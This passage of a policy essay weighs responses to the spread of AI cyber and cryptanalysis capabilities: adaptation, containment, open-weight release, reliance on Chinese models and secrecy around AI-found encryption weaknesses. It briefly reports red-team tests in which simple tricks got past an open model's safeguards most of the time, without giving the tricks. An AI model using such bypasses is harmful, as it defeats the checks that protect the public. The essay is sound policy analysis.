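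In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of a capability as given and describe how to prepare for it, with measures that "avoid, defend against and remedy" harmful uses. For example, police could avoid some cyberattacks on hospitals by arresting the groups responsible. Hospitals could defend themselves by repairing their software, and remedy successful attacks by keeping backups and practising how to treat patients without computers. These measures work regardless of who has the model or how they got it.

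In 2026, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 was released with similar abilities for anyone to download. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

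Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a reason to make Z.AI's model look reckless. But the US government's CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security research firm Irregular independently reached a similar view. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks, which suggests that there is still some time before openly available models can do the hardest kinds of hacking.

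Ten thousand discoveries don't make a hospital safer until someone writes fixes and the hospital installs them. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signatories' hope that everyone would "use the defenders' window". CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 three weeks after the letter.

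The main difficulty with relying on adaptation is that some defences take much longer to build than others. A software company can fix a flaw in a week, but a hospital may keep a scanner for ten years, and a country that wants to detect new diseases early has to train people and build laboratories. If dangerous models spread within four to ten months, some defences will be ready and others will be far from ready. The public's time to prepare also starts only when the developer reveals what its model can do, which may be long after the model is built.

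Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation "a complementary approach", and it works better alongside containment because every month that secure weights or chip controls add to the buffer gives more time for repairs. Toner is probably right that containment eventually fails, but a government preparing for a biological attack has good reason to delay that failure.

### Releasing models openly

Some researchers object that these positions all assume a danger nobody has measured. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. They reviewed the research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it "insufficient to effectively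 characterize the marginal risk". On this view, anyone who wants to stop a release should first show how much risk it would add and how well existing defences would protect against it.

Restrictions also take away the benefits of openness. A hospital with little money can run a free model to look for flaws in its own systems, and a university can study a model without asking its maker's permission. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities could help defenders too. Open weights also protect users from sudden withdrawal. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight in June, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it.

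The argument is strongest where the added risk is small, which is surely true of most models. Its weakness is that small additions can add up to a large one. If each new open model is only slightly better at hacking than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, and in two years anyone can have a model that nobody would have agreed to release in one step. Waiting for proof of harm is also a poor rule when one copy is enough to cause the harm, since the first proof may be an actual attack. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify banning almost any new technology.

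The House committees' November report on Chinese models shows how widely open weights spread when companies find them useful. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so officials can learn little from spending figures about how many businesses use these models.

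It is unclear how long it would take to remove Chinese open-weight AI models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models became entrenched. But in the committees' foreword, those figures describe equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI models, the foreword refers to "months of work", and DoorDash estimated six months for one model embedded in a larger system. Months seem plausible for a company that knows which models it is running. Finding the rest may take years, because developers adapt these models, rename them and build them into other products.

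Removing the models from American companies would make those companies less dependent on China and protect them from any hidden flaws in the models. It would not take the models away from the person who attacked the South Korean banks, whose access doesn't depend on those companies.

The committees also want American developers to offer an open-weight alternative, and Congress has advanced a bill to promote such models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such models could well reduce dependence on China. But attackers can download American models too, so a government that subsidises these models should first decide which abilities it is willing to give everyone.

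### The weaknesses in encryption

The events of December 2026 challenged all these positions. They concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. In July, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

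Publication had clear advantages in that case. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the method, so anyone could check it by running the code. The world was also still choosing the methods that will replace today's encryption, so designers could drop a bad one before anybody relied on it. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI breaks all the hard problems that encryption depends on.

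Unlike the earlier discoveries, the later ones affect cryptography that people use now. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models, and told the US government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

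*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to go further and asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China could steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

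The discoveries are good evidence for her view. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reports that Google had also progressed faster than expected, though to a lesser extent. Stopping every theft would not stop a fourth laboratory from doing the same. But all three companies have some of the best models and the most chips in the world, so a developer six months behind them might need another six months or longer. Secrecy could preserve that delay, although the announcement shortens it because other researchers now know there is something to find.

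The need for computing power may protect the public better than secrecy here. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, a spy who stole the method would still need a very large number of chips, which are much harder to smuggle out than a proof. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many chips it would take, and further research could reduce the number.

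The weaknesses don't affect the government's new *post-quantum* standards, encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, so defenders can switch to those. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to such methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Otto (2026) argues more broadly in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be able to change methods quickly instead of relying on a single one.

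The replacement encryption already exists, so this is about as favourable as adaptation gets. But many hospitals and small businesses will surely take longer to switch than two of the world's richest AI companies. New encryption also can't protect messages that have already been intercepted. A foreign intelligence agency that has been recording encrypted traffic for years can keep the recordings until it can read them, and no government can make it give them back.

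On balance, the companies seem right to withhold their methods while everyone else catches up, and Goldwasser seems right that they should keep looking. A pause wouldn't stop a rival's research, and it would leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first. But the secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and businesses have to pay for an expensive change without seeing the evidence for it. It is also hard to judge how much time remains, because the companies haven't disclosed the discovery dates.
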